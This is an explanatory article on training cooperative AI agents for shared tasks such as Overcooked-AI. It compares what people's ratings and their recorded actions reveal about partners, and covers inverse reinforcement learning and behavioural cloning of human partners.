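# Training cooperative AI agents on people's ratings as well as their observed actions

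## The cooperative setting and the two kinds of human data

Human-AI cooperation is a field of machine learning that studies how an artificial agent can share a task with a person. The agent might be a kitchen robot, a self-driving car or a teammate in a video game. The result depends on both the agent's decisions and the person's, and the developer controls only the agent's. People can supply two kinds of training data: recordings of their own actions as they do the task, and judgements of what the agent does. The person who acts alongside the agent is its partner. Whoever judges the agent is a rater, who may be the partner or an onlooker. A rating is any such judgement, whether a score, a thumbs up or down, a mark on one moment of play, or a choice between two episodes.

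Researchers in this field have long used recorded human actions as training data. They mostly collect ratings at the end, to learn how people liked the finished agent. What each kind of data could add during training depends on what the developer does not know about the agent's partner, which is easiest to see once the task is defined formally.

### One score, two players

Researchers usually describe a shared task as a cooperative Markov game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact definition. The game has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. In a kitchen, a state includes where both cooks stand, what they hold and what each pot contains. At every time step, the agent and its partner each choose an action from their own set of possible actions. A transition function gives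 the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both actions. A reward function $R$ gives both players the same number of points, called the task reward.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Training changes the agent's policy $\pi_A$. The partner's policy $\pi_H$ is simply how that person plays. Together the two determine the expected return:

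$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,R(s_t,a^A_t,a^H_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a^A_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the two players' actions. The formula adds up the task rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting a little less, and averages this sum over many episodes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-point reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 7.3 points. Discounting matters most in tasks with no end, where, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. Cooking episodes end, so Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, calculate the team score by adding up the points through the last step without discounting.

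A developer wants an agent that does well with people in general, including people it has never met. Yu and colleagues write this goal as maximising the average of $J$ over the distribution of human policies $\pi_H$. This is difficult because nobody knows that distribution.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to search for $\pi_A$. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning behaviour by trial and error in a changing environment. The agent starts with roughly random actions and plays many episodes, while the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns. Live people play too slowly to be the agent's partner for most of training, so something else has to replace them. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues use runs about 30,000 game steps a second. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning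 about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, collected about 18,000 steps of play between people for each kitchen they studied, less than a second's worth at that speed.

### Overcooked-AI

The kitchens come from Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. It has become the usual test bed for studying cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it for this purpose.

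Two cooks move around a small grid and make onion soup. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. A cook carries onions to a pot one at a time, and once the pot holds three, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A cook then fetches a dish, fills it with the soup and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever made it. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the object in front. The instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025) add that the two cooks cannot occupy the same tile, a rule that causes much of the trouble. Carroll and colleagues score episodes of 400 steps, so a team score of 200 means ten soups.

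An agent that acts at random will almost never complete this chain, and without a delivery it receives no reward to learn from. Developers therefore give small extra rewards for steps along the way. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), putting an onion in the pot earns 3 points. Carroll and colleagues reduced their extra rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only delivered soups earned a reward.

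Five kitchens have become standard. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter route to some jobs than to others. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which both cooks must move in compatible directions. Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate areas, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the fast method is to pass onions across a central counter, but few pairs discover this right away.

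### Training with copies of itself

The easiest stand-in for the partner is the agent itself. In self-play, one policy controls both players, and training maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$. Self-play produced programs that beat expert players at Go, but Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and picks a branch that guarantees it 3 points. When the human opponent errs, it gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points because it assumes the human will play the matching move. When the human errs, both get 1 point, the worst result available.

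Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake, because a policy that scores best with its own copy can be among the worst with a stranger. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who must each pull one of ten identical levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and the pair soon settles on one lever and wins every time. But agents from separate training runs match only one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 points. If one lever is instead worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1, self-play still settles on a 1-point lever because it scores higher. Two strangers who choose at random among those nine average about 0.11 points, whereas two who both reason that the 0.9-point lever is the only one they can agree on score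 0.9.

Partners in the kitchens also need compatible conventions. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) shows two self-play agents in Counter Circuit, one that learned to circulate clockwise and one that learned to circulate counterclockwise. Each does well with a copy of itself, but the two struggle together. Carroll and colleagues saw similar trouble when they paired self-play agents with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, rebuilt Cramped Room and found that their agent delivered about 7.5 dishes an episode with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people.

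How much of this comes from clashing habits is less clear than the lever game suggests. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training, but started each practice episode from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. Every agent still trained only with itself. The table gives the reported average team scores.

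| Kitchen | With its own copy | With an agent from another run | With an agent from another run, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Performance did not drop in two of the five kitchens, and in the other three much of the loss disappeared once the agents had practised in a wider range of situations. Many agents had failed because a slightly different partner led them into unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged that training on enough varied states might recover most of the lost performance, and in Forced Coordination it nearly does. However, these results come from pairs of AI agents, and human partners vary more than agents from a second training run.

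Gessler and colleagues later built harder kitchens with hidden information, where varied practice is not enough. Self-play agents average between 145 and 195 points with their own copies, depending on the kitchen, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) largely closed that gap. It had language models write the policy as a computer program and improve it by running it against itself. Policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored between 137 and 211 together. The models were told to write for an unknown partner, an instruction that ordinary self-play lacks. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. In their tests, every partner was a program with the same objective.

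### What the developer does not know

A person acts differently from a copy of the agent and wants different things. When the agent and a person do well together, the agent may have contributed little. Actions and ratings differ greatly in how much information they provide about what people will do, what they want, and how much the agent contributed.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the agent needs to predict its partner's next move. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. In this layout, the fastest plan is for the person to turn back and add the onion while the agent delivers the soup. People rarely work that out, and this one is probably about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes a perfect partner goes for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot. Hu and colleagues observe that if developers could predict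 human moves accurately in every situation, cooperation would reduce to learning the best response to those predictions. Recorded actions are the natural data for making them, since a thumbs down at the end of an episode gives almost no information about where the partner will walk. Each step of a recording pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Behavioural cloning uses these pairs to learn to predict a person's next action, which produces a simulated partner.

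The game as defined so far assumes that both players want the points. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. In its version, the reward depends on a number $\theta$ that only the human knows, but the robot must still maximise the human's reward. In a small example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 paperclips are worth $90\theta$. Paperclips alone are therefore best when $\theta$ is above 5/9, staples alone when it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. Even with perfect knowledge of its machinery, the robot can't work out which option is best without information about $\theta$.

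When an agent and a person work toward different dishes, they can lose points as well as goodwill. Yu and colleagues describe a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where the tomatoes are further away. Agents trained to score points learn to cook only onion soup. When such an agent is paired with a person who prefers tomatoes, it drops onions into the person's half-filled pot, which makes a soup nobody ordered.

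People may also care who does which job. In the study by McDonald and Gonzalez, human partners delivered a growing share of the dishes over 20 episodes with an AI cook, although the team's output did not change. They may have liked delivering, or they may have learned that this particular agent was good at filling pots. The study had only 23 participants and did not ask them directly about their motives, so the counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

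Ratings are more direct evidence of what people want, since a rater can object to behaviour that doesn't lower the score. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports collecting ratings because the score alone cannot show whether an agent is frustrating to work with. In one of its kitchens, a change in training did not improve the score but led to more favourable ratings. The study used these ratings to evaluate finished agents. To train agents on ratings, developers usually need a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge new behaviour. Actions also provide some evidence of what people want, as the person who keeps fetching tomatoes shows, but somebody has to interpret it.

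Training must also account for whether the agent or the person was responsible for a good result. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, illustrate this with an agent and a person on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle aside and take the coin, or pull it out of the way so that the person can. The task reward is the same either way, even though the person's experience differs. Rewarding the agent whenever the person reaches a goal would favour helping, but people often reach their goals unaided, and the agent would then be rewarded without having helped. Gao and colleagues call this the human-agent credit assignment problem. In their tests in the team game *Honor of Kings*, such misplaced rewards could teach an agent the wrong behaviour and even reduce its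 ability to do the task.

Neither ratings nor recordings alone can show how much the agent contributed to the result. A rating of the outcome combines the agent's contribution with its partner's. A recording shows what happened in one episode, but not what would have happened with a different agent. Recordings become informative when they include a comparison, such as the same people playing with an earlier version of the agent. People also compensate for the agent's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents in Cramped Room, after picking up a soup, kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when a person in the top right corner was blocking it, and that people learned to keep out of the way. The smooth teamwork then counts toward the pair's shared score, even though the human supplied it.

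### A toy kitchen

A much smaller kitchen, with invented numbers, makes these differences easy to calculate. The agent cooks soup and decides once, for the whole episode, whether to deliver the finished soups itself or pass them across a counter to its partner. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points. If the agent delivers the soups itself, the team delivers five and earns 100 points. If it passes them and the partner collects them, the team delivers only four and earns 80, because handing over takes time. If the partner leaves them on the counter, the team delivers one and earns 20.

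Let $p$ be the probability that the partner collects the soups. Passing then earns $80p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 60p$ points on average, which is 50 if the partner collects half the time and 80 if the partner always collects. Delivering earns 100 whatever the partner does.

Some partners in this kitchen care only about points, while others also want to deliver soups themselves. The task reward doesn't reflect this difference, since a soup earns 20 points whoever delivers it. But a partner who likes to deliver may prefer an 80-point episode with four deliveries of their own to a 100-point episode spent watching the agent. The developer knows neither $p$ nor which kind of partner the agent is working with. If the partner delivers four soups, the developer also can't tell how many of those deliveries are due to the new agent, because an earlier version may have passed some of its soups to the partner,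 who may already have been delivering two per episode.

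## Deciding whether ratings are needed: what they show that actions do not

Collecting ratings takes people's time, so a developer who already has recordings of play needs a reason to do it. The usual reason is that people's actions don't fully reveal what they think of the agent. Someone who dislikes how the agent works will often adapt to it, and may then make the same moves as someone who is content. How far this argument holds depends on the task, and the toy kitchen is simple enough to show why.

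### Two partners who act alike

The agent in that kitchen can deliver the soups itself for 100 points, or pass them to its partner for 80 points if the partner collects them all. Suppose half of all partners want to deliver soups themselves and the other half care only about points, so the developer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 before seeing any evidence.

The agent now delivers every soup. A partner who cares only about points keeps out of the way, because that is the fastest plan. A partner who wanted to deliver finds that the agent always gets there first, gives up, and keeps out of the way as well. Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change the developer's odds:

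$$\frac{P(\text{wants to deliver}\mid \text{obs})}{P(\text{does not}\mid \text{obs})}=\frac{P(\text{wants to deliver})}{P(\text{does not})}\times\frac{P(\text{obs}\mid \text{wants to deliver})}{P(\text{obs}\mid \text{does not})}$$

If both kinds of partner keep out of the way equally often, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 50:50 however many episodes the developer watches. A model trained on the recordings could predict every move, and the developer still couldn't tell from it which partners wanted the job.

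Suppose the developer also asks for a rating after the agent takes a soup. A partner who wants to deliver rates this "bad" with probability 0.7, and one who does not with probability 0.2. A bad rating is therefore 3.5 times as likely from a partner who wants to deliver, so one bad rating raises the probability that the partner wants to deliver from 0.5 to 0.78. Two bad ratings would raise it to 0.92, while a single good rating would lower it from 0.5 to 0.27.

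The figure of 0.92 depends on the two ratings being independent once we know what the partner wants. If a rater is harsh about everything, that harshness lowers both ratings, and in the extreme case the second rating adds no information to the first.

Ratings are worth collecting only if they could change what the agent does. Suppose a partner who wants to deliver values each of their own deliveries at 6 points, on top of what the team earns, and that both kinds of partner collect every soup the agent passes. If $q$ is the probability that the partner wants to deliver, passing is worth $80+24q$ on average. That exceeds the 100 points from delivering once $q$ is above 0.83, which takes two bad ratings. If the partner valued each delivery at only 4 extra points, passing would be worth at most 96. The agent should then deliver regardless of the ratings, so the developer doesn't need to collect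 them.

### Adapting without approving

People do adapt to agents they rate poorly. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams that solved problems in weekly chat sessions with an AI teammate. In nine teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quiet members to contribute. Students with the encouraging agent used more social language from the first session, but in every session they rated their agent less helpful than the other teams rated theirs. Someone who read only the chats could have mistaken the friendly tone for approval of the agent.

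The students' other judgements were more favourable. Teams with the supportive agent at first rated themselves lower than the other teams did on building on each other's ideas, but by the end they rated themselves higher. They also called the agent a teammate more often. A developer who asked only about helpfulness, or only in the first week, would have seen less favourable ratings than one who asked about teamwork in the last week.

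People can also adapt to an AI teammate by doing more. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people who steered through rings with an AI teammate made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although the AI made about as many as a human in its role. The paper interprets this as people trying to compensate for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. From the number of movements alone, one could just as well conclude that they were enthusiastic.

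### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal method for working out what people want from what they do. It starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. To infer the reward, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act.

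Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which only the person knows the number $\theta$, and the robot has to infer it as they both act. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. At each step, both see the state, act, and observe each other's action, and the robot updates its probabilities from the person's action. If the robot sees that someone wants coffee, it should help them get it without wanting coffee itself.

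As an example of this update, suppose paperclips are worth $\theta$ each and staples are worth $1-\theta$. Before the robot chooses its large batch, the person makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and knows that the person makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3. If the person makes two staples, the robot considers every value from 0 to 1/3 equally likely. The average is 1/6, so the robot does best by acting as if $\theta$ were 1/6, and it makes 90 staples.

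A person who knows this has a reason to teach the robot. At $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas if the person made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, starting with two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$ and starting with one of each yields 51, so one of each is the best start for every $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone working alone would choose it only at $\theta=0.5$.

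A rating can be treated as an action in the same game, taken only to inform the agent. Moves and ratings then differ only in how strongly each depends on what the person wants. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how strong the robot expected this dependence to be. When it expected no dependence, it learned nothing from the person's actions, as in the toy kitchen with two partners who act alike. It also had trouble when it expected perfect play, because many different preferences led to the same best path. It did best in between, when it expected the person to pick the better action usually but not always.

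Even perfect recordings of people's actions would leave their goals uncertain. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many rewards can fit the same behaviour in one environment. A reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal, and doubling every reward would not change what a person does. The more serious problem for cooperation is that two people with different goals may have the same best plan.

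The behavioural model may also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most algorithms assume people choose the best action apart from some random error, and that real data visibly depart from this. They also cite a proof that learning the behavioural model and the reward together from the same recordings always leaves degenerate solutions, even for an algorithm that favours simple explanations. A recording of a partner standing aside fits both a partner who does not care about delivering and one who cares but has given up.

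### When actions are enough

The case for ratings weakens as soon as the two kinds of partner behave differently. For example, if partners who want to deliver race the agent to the pot in 60% of episodes and other partners do so in 20%, seeing one race raises the probability that the partner wants to deliver from 0.5 to 0.75, and seeing two raises it to 0.9. A race is then almost as informative as a bad rating and doesn't require partners to fill in a form.

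The developer has to know those percentages, though, and they have to stay accurate. Suppose a partner who wants to deliver races a few times, loses, and stops trying. An agent that still expects 60% and 20% treats every episode without a race as evidence that the partner is content, since such an episode has a probability of 0.4 with a partner who wants to deliver and 0.8 with one who is content. Starting from 0.5, three of these episodes lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the partner wants to deliver to 0.11, even though the partner still wants to. Interpreting ratings also depends on assumed percentages, but a partner who has stopped racing can still give a bad rating.

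Another remedy is to watch people in more than one situation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves, for one standard behavioural model, that even a perfectly known policy does not determine the reward, but that knowing how the same person acts under sufficiently different transition rules does, up to a constant. In the toy kitchen, the developer could move the serving area so that the partner's deliveries slowed the team down. Someone who cares only about points would leave the soup to the agent, while someone who loves delivering would walk over anyway. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the person's policy in each setting, which a few episodes cannot provide. A developer can also prepare the agent for many possible preferences without identifying any one person's. Hidden-utility self-play does this by giving simulated partners private goals.

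There is good evidence from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that people's actions carry more information than they appear to. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and together try to play cards onto shared stacks in the right order. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often the cards people played should have failed, given the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In 425 online games between people, the predicted failure rate was 31.4%, but the actual rate was 5.3%. Players probably learned much more from which hint their partner chose, and when, than from the hint's literal meaning.

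An agent can also benefit from this. One AI in the data, called Full, interprets a person's hints as signals to play or discard. It failed on 15.4% of its plays, compared with the 32.3% predicted from the hints' literal meaning. But people's hints conveyed information about cards, and the measure was not designed to detect whether they liked their partner.

Ratings can also leave it unclear what people want. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers raters who compare short clips of behaviour and tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. If the clips are equally long, adding one point to the reward at every time step leaves every comparison unchanged. But in a task that ends when the agent finishes, the extra point can make the agent drag the job out. The ratings fit both reward functions, so other evidence is needed to show that people want the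 task finished.

### Whether people like the agents that score well

If people preferred whichever agent helped them score more, the task reward would already contain most of what ratings could add. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested for this preference in 241 people who played Hanabi. Each played four games with one AI agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. After each set of four, they answered questions on seven-point scales. The researchers calculated a teamwork rating by adding up six of the answers, which covered matters such as trust, predictability and teamwork. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point in their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner who scored well.

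One of the eight agents moved at random. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. All the measures except the first come from games between AI agents.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score the person and agent earned together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
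| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often the agent discarded a card it knew it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Among the agents that tried to play, the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared is 0.04). Including the random agent raises the correlation because people scored badly with it and rated it badly. The remaining rows are a weaker basis for comparison because they have only one value per agent, for at most eight agents.

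Despite the low correlation, some of the results suggest that the ratings are not mostly noise. The two agents that scored best when playing with unrelated AI agents, at about 16 points out of 25, received low ratings from people. Agents trained not to rely on private conventions scored between 12.5 and 14.8 on the same test, but their ratings were among the highest. Participants could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. These presses show where in a game the questionable moves occurred, which a final score does not. Of the presses that came after the agent had played a card, 43% followed a card that was certain to fail given the information the agent already had.

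*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap between score and preference. A person and an agent each steered a marker around a circular area to intercept moving targets, and their points went into one team score. Each of the 287 participants played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, once with at most five targets on screen and once with at most 15. They then rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

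One agent ignored what the person was doing and planned the most valuable route for itself. A second, considerate agent used the same planner but left alone any target the person had clicked on or would reach along the way. With few targets, the agent that ignored people produced the best team score, and the considerate agent came close behind. Yet participants chose the considerate agent in 65% of its comparisons and the agent that ignored them in 20%. With many targets, they chose the considerate agent in 62% and the other in 23%, and the considerate agent's team score was at least as good.

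Mayer and colleagues then looked for what predicted these choices. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect once the analysis included other features of the game. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person was already pursuing. Measures from the game log predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. The ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many.

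That comparison makes the ratings look better than they should, because participants gave them immediately before choosing, so both answers partly record the same fresh impression. The study also weakens the case for training on ratings in one respect. The log already records every taken target, so once a developer knows that people mind this, a simple rule can prevent it. The considerate agent follows such a rule, and people liked it although nobody had trained it on ratings. Asking people was necessary to find out what bothered them, but that may take far fewer answers than training a reward model.

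People sometimes do prefer the agent that scores higher. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable habits. During training, the agent received private bonuses or penalties for delivering dishes, plating soup and filling pots. Their sizes changed at random between episodes and the agent could see them, so a single policy learned many ways of working. In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent, with all its adjustments set to neutral, with an ordinary self-play agent in the five standard kitchens. In four kitchens, teams with the adjustable agent delivered more dishes and most people preferred it. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it had neither advantage. A developer choosing between these two agents could have relied on the score without collecting ratings.

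These results can be reconciled. When one agent is plainly worse at the task, people notice, and they prefer the agents that score higher. For example, ordinary self-play agents get in people's way, so the team makes fewer deliveries, and the random Hanabi agent ruins its partner's game. Once all the agents are reasonably capable, other qualities matter more to people than skill.

The second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez identified one thing that ratings show and actions do not, which is how much people enjoy having control over their partner. In the experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the adjustable agent. In one version, the person could encourage or discourage the agent from delivering dishes and from putting onions in pots. In another, the settings were visible but fixed, and in the third they were hidden. After each round, participants rated their partner on a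 21-step scale. For the same number of dishes delivered, they rated the partner they could control 1.4 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. One additional dish raised enjoyment by 1.2 steps, slightly less than control did.

Participants then chose a partner for a final round, with a bonus for each dish. In every kitchen, the researchers' model predicted that most would choose the partner they could control. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a preference for a predictable partner. It may also reflect inexperience, because people had only three rounds to try the controls. Either way, the settings are useful evidence, because a person who tells the agent to stop delivering has answered the question in the toy kitchen without giving a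 rating.

### Choosing to stay with the agent

Even a reliable rating solves only half of the toy problem. A developer may be certain that a partner wants to deliver and still not know $p$, the probability that this partner collects the soups from the counter. Recordings of play remain the better source for estimating $p$, even if they leave the partner's preferences unclear.

Some actions also reveal approval more directly than a questionnaire. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, argued early on for observing whether people choose to keep working with an agent. On a questionnaire, people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. A choice that determines how the next round goes affects the person making it, and is closer to the decision to adopt a product.

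In their game, Coins, two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. The players' interests conflict because any coin earns its collector a point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that also valued the other player's reward, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones. Participants rated how "warm" and "well-intentioned" each agent seemed, which formed a warmth rating, and how "competent" and "intelligent" it seemed, which formed a competence rating.

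In two studies with about 100 people each, these ratings predicted which agents people said they preferred better than the participants' own scores did. People were fairly consistent when they rated the same agent again. In the first study, agreement for "warm" was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. In a third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. This study raised every payoff by two points so that nobody could lose points. Each additional point in the warmth rating roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent. A model based on warmth and competence fit these decisions better than one based on the participant's score, with values of 0.24 and 0.10 on a statistical measure of fit.

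How competent an agent seemed had no clear effect on whether people chose to stay with it. In the first two studies, when agents seemed equally warm, people were even slightly less likely to stay with the one that seemed more competent, a result that McKee and colleagues did not expect or explain. The game may partly explain the weight people gave to warmth, because a skilful selfish agent in Coins takes points directly from its partner. Warmth may matter less in a kitchen game with a shared score.

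McKee and colleagues concluded that people's stated preferences correspond closely to their choices, because warmth predicted both. But the studies had different participants, so the results do not show whether a person's stated preference matches their own later choice.

Whether a partner stays also depends on the alternative. A partner who wants to deliver soups may stay with an agent that takes them all if the only other option is to cook alone. If that partner leaves, the developer learns that something was wrong, but not whether it was the soups, the collisions or boredom. A bad rating given just after the agent takes a soup is much easier to connect to its cause.

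## Learning a model of the partner from observed actions

In the toy kitchen, passing soups works only if the partner collects them, which happens with probability $p$. A real task has thousands of such unknown probabilities, one set for each situation the two players can get into. A partner model estimates all of them together. Given a situation, it returns a probability for each action a person might take. Drawing actions from those probabilities simulates a partner that can play millions of practice steps with the agent.

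### From recordings to a simulated partner

Carroll and colleagues first recruited players online and recorded pairs playing together for about 1,200 steps at a time. They discarded unfinished games and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Each game has two players, so splitting it by player doubles the number of recordings.

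The next step is to describe each situation in numbers. With so few games, a network given the whole grid has trouble learning which details matter. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave their network 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the player's position relative to the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest ready pot.

Behavioural cloning then fits the network to the recordings. Let $\hat\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a network with adjustable weights $\phi$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Training searches for the weights with the lowest cross-entropy loss over the $N$ recorded steps:

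$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat\pi_\phi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to what people did. Suppose people collected the soup in six of the ten recorded moments when one stood on the counter. A model that predicts collection with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. One that predicts 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible here, so cloning reproduces the frequencies in the data. The loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving probability 0.001 to something a person then does gives a loss of 6.9 for that step, compared with 1.8 for guessing evenly among Overcooked's six actions.

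Some recordings have to be kept out of training and used for testing. Carroll and colleagues split the games at random into two groups and trained a model to imitate the players in each. The agent trained with one model and met the other, the proxy human, only in tests. From several attempts, the researchers picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, since a real person probably plays a little better than a model trained to imitate one.

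A clone with a low loss can still play badly. One odd move can lead to a situation that no recording covers, where the next prediction is even worse. The clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

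Finally, the developer puts the clone into the simulator as the second player. From the agent's side, the partner is now just part of how the kitchen behaves:

$$T_\phi(s'\mid s,a^A)=\sum_{a^H}\hat\pi_\phi(a^H\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a^A,a^H)$$

$T$ is the game's own transition function, and $T_\phi$ averages it over the clone's possible actions. Any single-player reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent. But in most kitchens, agents that practised with a competent clone from the start learned to let the clone do the cooking. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. The Forced Coordination kitchen didn't need this, because neither player can score alone there.

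### What the cloned partner added

Carroll and colleagues compared the resulting agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a small population that had trained together, and the clone itself. They also trained a benchmark agent directly with the proxy human. When each played with the proxy, the self-play and population agents struggled to match even the clone. The agent trained with the clone did better and came closer to the benchmark. But the clone and the proxy were built from games in the same pool, so they resembled each other more than either resembled a new person.

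Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall lead was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

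The clone predicted these people much less accurately than it predicted the proxy, but it still helped because self-play agents were worse at predicting people's moves. Their predictions were often confidently wrong, and the researchers had to set a floor of 0.001 under every probability to calculate the loss. The clone had some human habits, and agents trained with it learned to use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, as people do. In Coordination Ring, they kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

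The benefit may also have come from the clone's randomness, since a clone acts less predictably than a trained agent and so leads its partner into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the population agent should have been robust to variety and still did poorly. But that population had only three members, and Gessler and colleagues' later results with varied starting situations make the explanation more plausible than it was in 2019.

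### Getting by with few recordings, or none

Clones were weakest in the kitchens where coordination is hardest, and collecting more recordings to improve them is expensive. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to get more out of the same data. A clone usually starts as a network with random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data show otherwise. Yang and colleagues instead started with the weights of a self-play agent that could already cook, so the clone only had to learn from the recordings how people depart from good play. In tests with simulated humans, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, while agents trained with the improved clones did best.

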